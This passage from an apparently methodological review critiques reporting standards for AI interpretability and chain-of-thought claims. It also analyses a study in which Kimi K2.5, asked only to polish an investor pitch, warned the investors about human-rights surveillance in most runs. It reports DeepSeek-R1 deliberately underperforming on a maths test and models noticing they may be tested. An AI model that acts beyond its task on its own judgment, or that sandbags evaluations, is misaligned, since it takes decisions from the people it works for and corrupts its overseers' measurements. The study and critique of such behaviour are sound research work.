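11. Does the result hold on data that played no part in suggesting it?
12. Does the wording match the evidence, and does the claim name the models and prompts it covers?

Problems with the third and fifth questions are the most serious, because they can reverse the direction of an effect no matter how large the sample is. Having too few rollouts mainly makes the answer uncertain.

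### Published reporting standards

Most published standards focus on whether a paper has the right kind of evidence for its claims. The checklist for the NeurIPS machine learning conference, reproduced in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), includes an item on whether a paper's claims match its results and reflect how far those results are likely to generalise. This item covers the twelfth question above in general terms.

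*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific list of what researchers should state when they study models' internals: the quantity they measured, whether their method and their claim are associational, interventional or counterfactual, which alternatives remain, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result applies. In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, the wording of 53.5% could suggest stronger evidence than the method provided. The figure falls to 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" don't count.

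These percentages depend heavily on which language model assigned the codes. The share of overstated claims ranged from 34% to 66% across the seven models that repeated the exercise. Joshi and colleagues also treat the common verb "encodes" inconsistently. In their checklist, "X encodes Y" needs only associational evidence, but the pilot study's codebook puts "encodes" in the highest category. An author could follow the checklist and still be counted as overstating the evidence by two levels.

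Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that authors should state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it and number its assumptions. For each core assumption, authors should provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it. This last requirement would be a good addition to the twelve questions. In Lin and Liu's audit, coders found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 30 papers, but they saw only abstracts and basic details, so they would almost certainly have missed one. A smaller audit that searched the main text of ten papers also found none.

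*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes papers that report only answers, papers that also show reasoning traces and papers that check the steps. It also proposes an intervention faithfulness rate, the share of deliberate edits to a trace that change the answer as expected. Under this measure, every edit that the model repairs counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. The model that Kang and colleagues tested on addition would score only about 3 to 12%, although it followed its written working completely when both copies of a number agreed. The formula also does not account for a placebo edit.

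*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) gives the most weight to interventions that keep the amount of computation the same, which is a reason to make a placebo edit the same length as the edit being tested.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a short "licensing statement" for each claim. The statement lists every link from the model's computation to its trace, its output and an outside monitor's verdict, and marks each as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion is licensed if every link it needs is supported, conditionally licensed if some are only assumed, and not licensed if any is unsupported.

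This makes untested assumptions easy to see, but it lets researchers who run no test claim more than researchers whose test is inconclusive. In the worked example, the link from computation to trace counts as unsupported because the tests were inconclusive, while the link from trace to answer counts as assumed because nobody tested it. A separate label for "tested, inconclusive" would fix this. The example also allows reliance on a monitor that was right in 22 of 22 cases. A monitor with a true accuracy of 85% would do that about 3% of the time, so the statement should include a margin of error.

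Neither Lin and Liu's list nor the one from Joshi and colleagues includes the number of prompts, the number of comparisons or the smallest detectable effect, so a paper could follow either list carefully and still report noise.

### Why Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle

Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email pitching a company to investors. The company's files include a legal review showing that its main client, a government agency in Myanmar, uses the product to track an ethnic minority. Kimi warned the investors about this in 65% of runs. The researchers call such a warning whistleblowing. They then changed the files or the instructions.

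| Change | Whistleblowing |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Surveillance content replaced with routine content | 0% |
| Surveillance of people replaced with surveillance of vehicles | 35% |
| Sentence about an automated workflow removed | 51% |
| Files state that investors face no financial risk | 54% |
| Files state that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| Myanmar replaced with Sweden | 59% |
| Several of these factors removed together | about 3% |
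| Email goes to landlords instead of investors | 11% |

The drop from 65% to 0% leaves no real doubt that something in the surveillance content triggers the whistleblowing in this scenario. The replacement removed the ethical, legal and financial concerns together, so it doesn't show which of them matters. The vehicle edit is more specific, and the researchers checked that it worked as intended. When they made the model justify its changes to the email, it no longer mentioned human rights, and mentions of ethics fell from 84% to 26%. Such checks are necessary because an edit may not have its intended effect. In another scenario, they told DeepSeek-R1 they wanted to measure its maximum ability in maths, but it still deliberately underperformed in 34.9% of runs, often after explaining the instruction away.

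The smaller effects are less certain. The researchers later questioned Kimi about 70 whistleblowing runs, which suggests a little over 100 runs per condition and a margin of error of about 13 points. The drops of 11 points for financial risk and 9 for legality could each be due to chance, although the much lower rate when the edits were combined shows that ethics isn't the only factor.

The same caution applies to the finding that strong motives can hide weaker ones. Changing the country lowered whistleblowing by 6 points on its own and by 16 points (from 19% to 3%) after the researchers removed several other factors. With 100 runs per condition, the 16-point drop is clear, but the 10-point gap between the two drops is within its margin of error of about 16 points. The evidence for an interaction is stronger on the logit scale, where the fall from 19% to 3% is very large.

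Aditya and Gerson conclude that ethical concern about surveillance is the largest single driver, with about three times the effect of any other single change. But by their own figures, removing the workflow sentence had nearly half the effect of the vehicle edit, and sending the email to landlords had a much larger effect than either. The ranking depends on how drastic each edit was, and there is no common unit for comparing them. It also changes with the scenario. When the surveillance helped to relocate people for a building project, a general statement that everything was lawful cut whistleblowing from 62% to 33%, about as much as the vehicle edit did in the original scenario.

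The finding about stated motives is also less secure than it looks. In its justifications for changing the email, Kimi cited investor protection in 100% of whistleblowing runs, legal compliance in 97% and ethics in 84%, yet removing the ethical content had the largest effect of the edits aimed at these motives. The researchers infer that Kimi overstates motives involving obligations. But in the investor edit, they only told Kimi that investors faced no financial risk, and the investors would still have received a misleading pitch. Replacing the investors lowered the rate by 54 points. If that counts as removing the investor motive, then removing the most cited motive had the largest effect. When the researchers made Kimi rank its motives, it put human rights first, which fits the vehicle edit better.

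Rates were 88% when the email went to the company's board, 29% for a reporter and 11% for landlords, so the recipient matters, but these results don't show why. Aditya and Gerson think the model is protecting people who might lose money. It could also be judging what is relevant or proper to disclose, since telling the board keeps the information inside the company and a landlord has little use for it.

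The researchers excluded runs in which Kimi mentioned that it might be in a test. These were under 10% of runs, so including them could only move the 65% to between about 58% and 69%, which is too little to affect the main results. The researchers also report that whistleblowing rates were nearly identical in runs with and without such a mention. If they compared about 10 runs with a mention to 100 without, the margin of error would be around 31 points, so the comparison could have missed a large effect.

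All of these edits changed the prompt, so they show which facts Kimi responded to, but not whether those facts affected its decision through its written reasoning. The researchers briefly tried resampling the reasoning and report no promising results. On the scale above, the surveillance content in the prompt is needed for whistleblowing, while sentences about ethics in the trace only accompany it. To test whether the reasoning matters, the researchers could reject and redraw every ethical sentence, as they did with the sentences about the earlier instance in DeepSeek-R1's traces. They could also take traces written about people under surveillance, change the details to match the vehicle version, cut off the decision, and paste them into that version.
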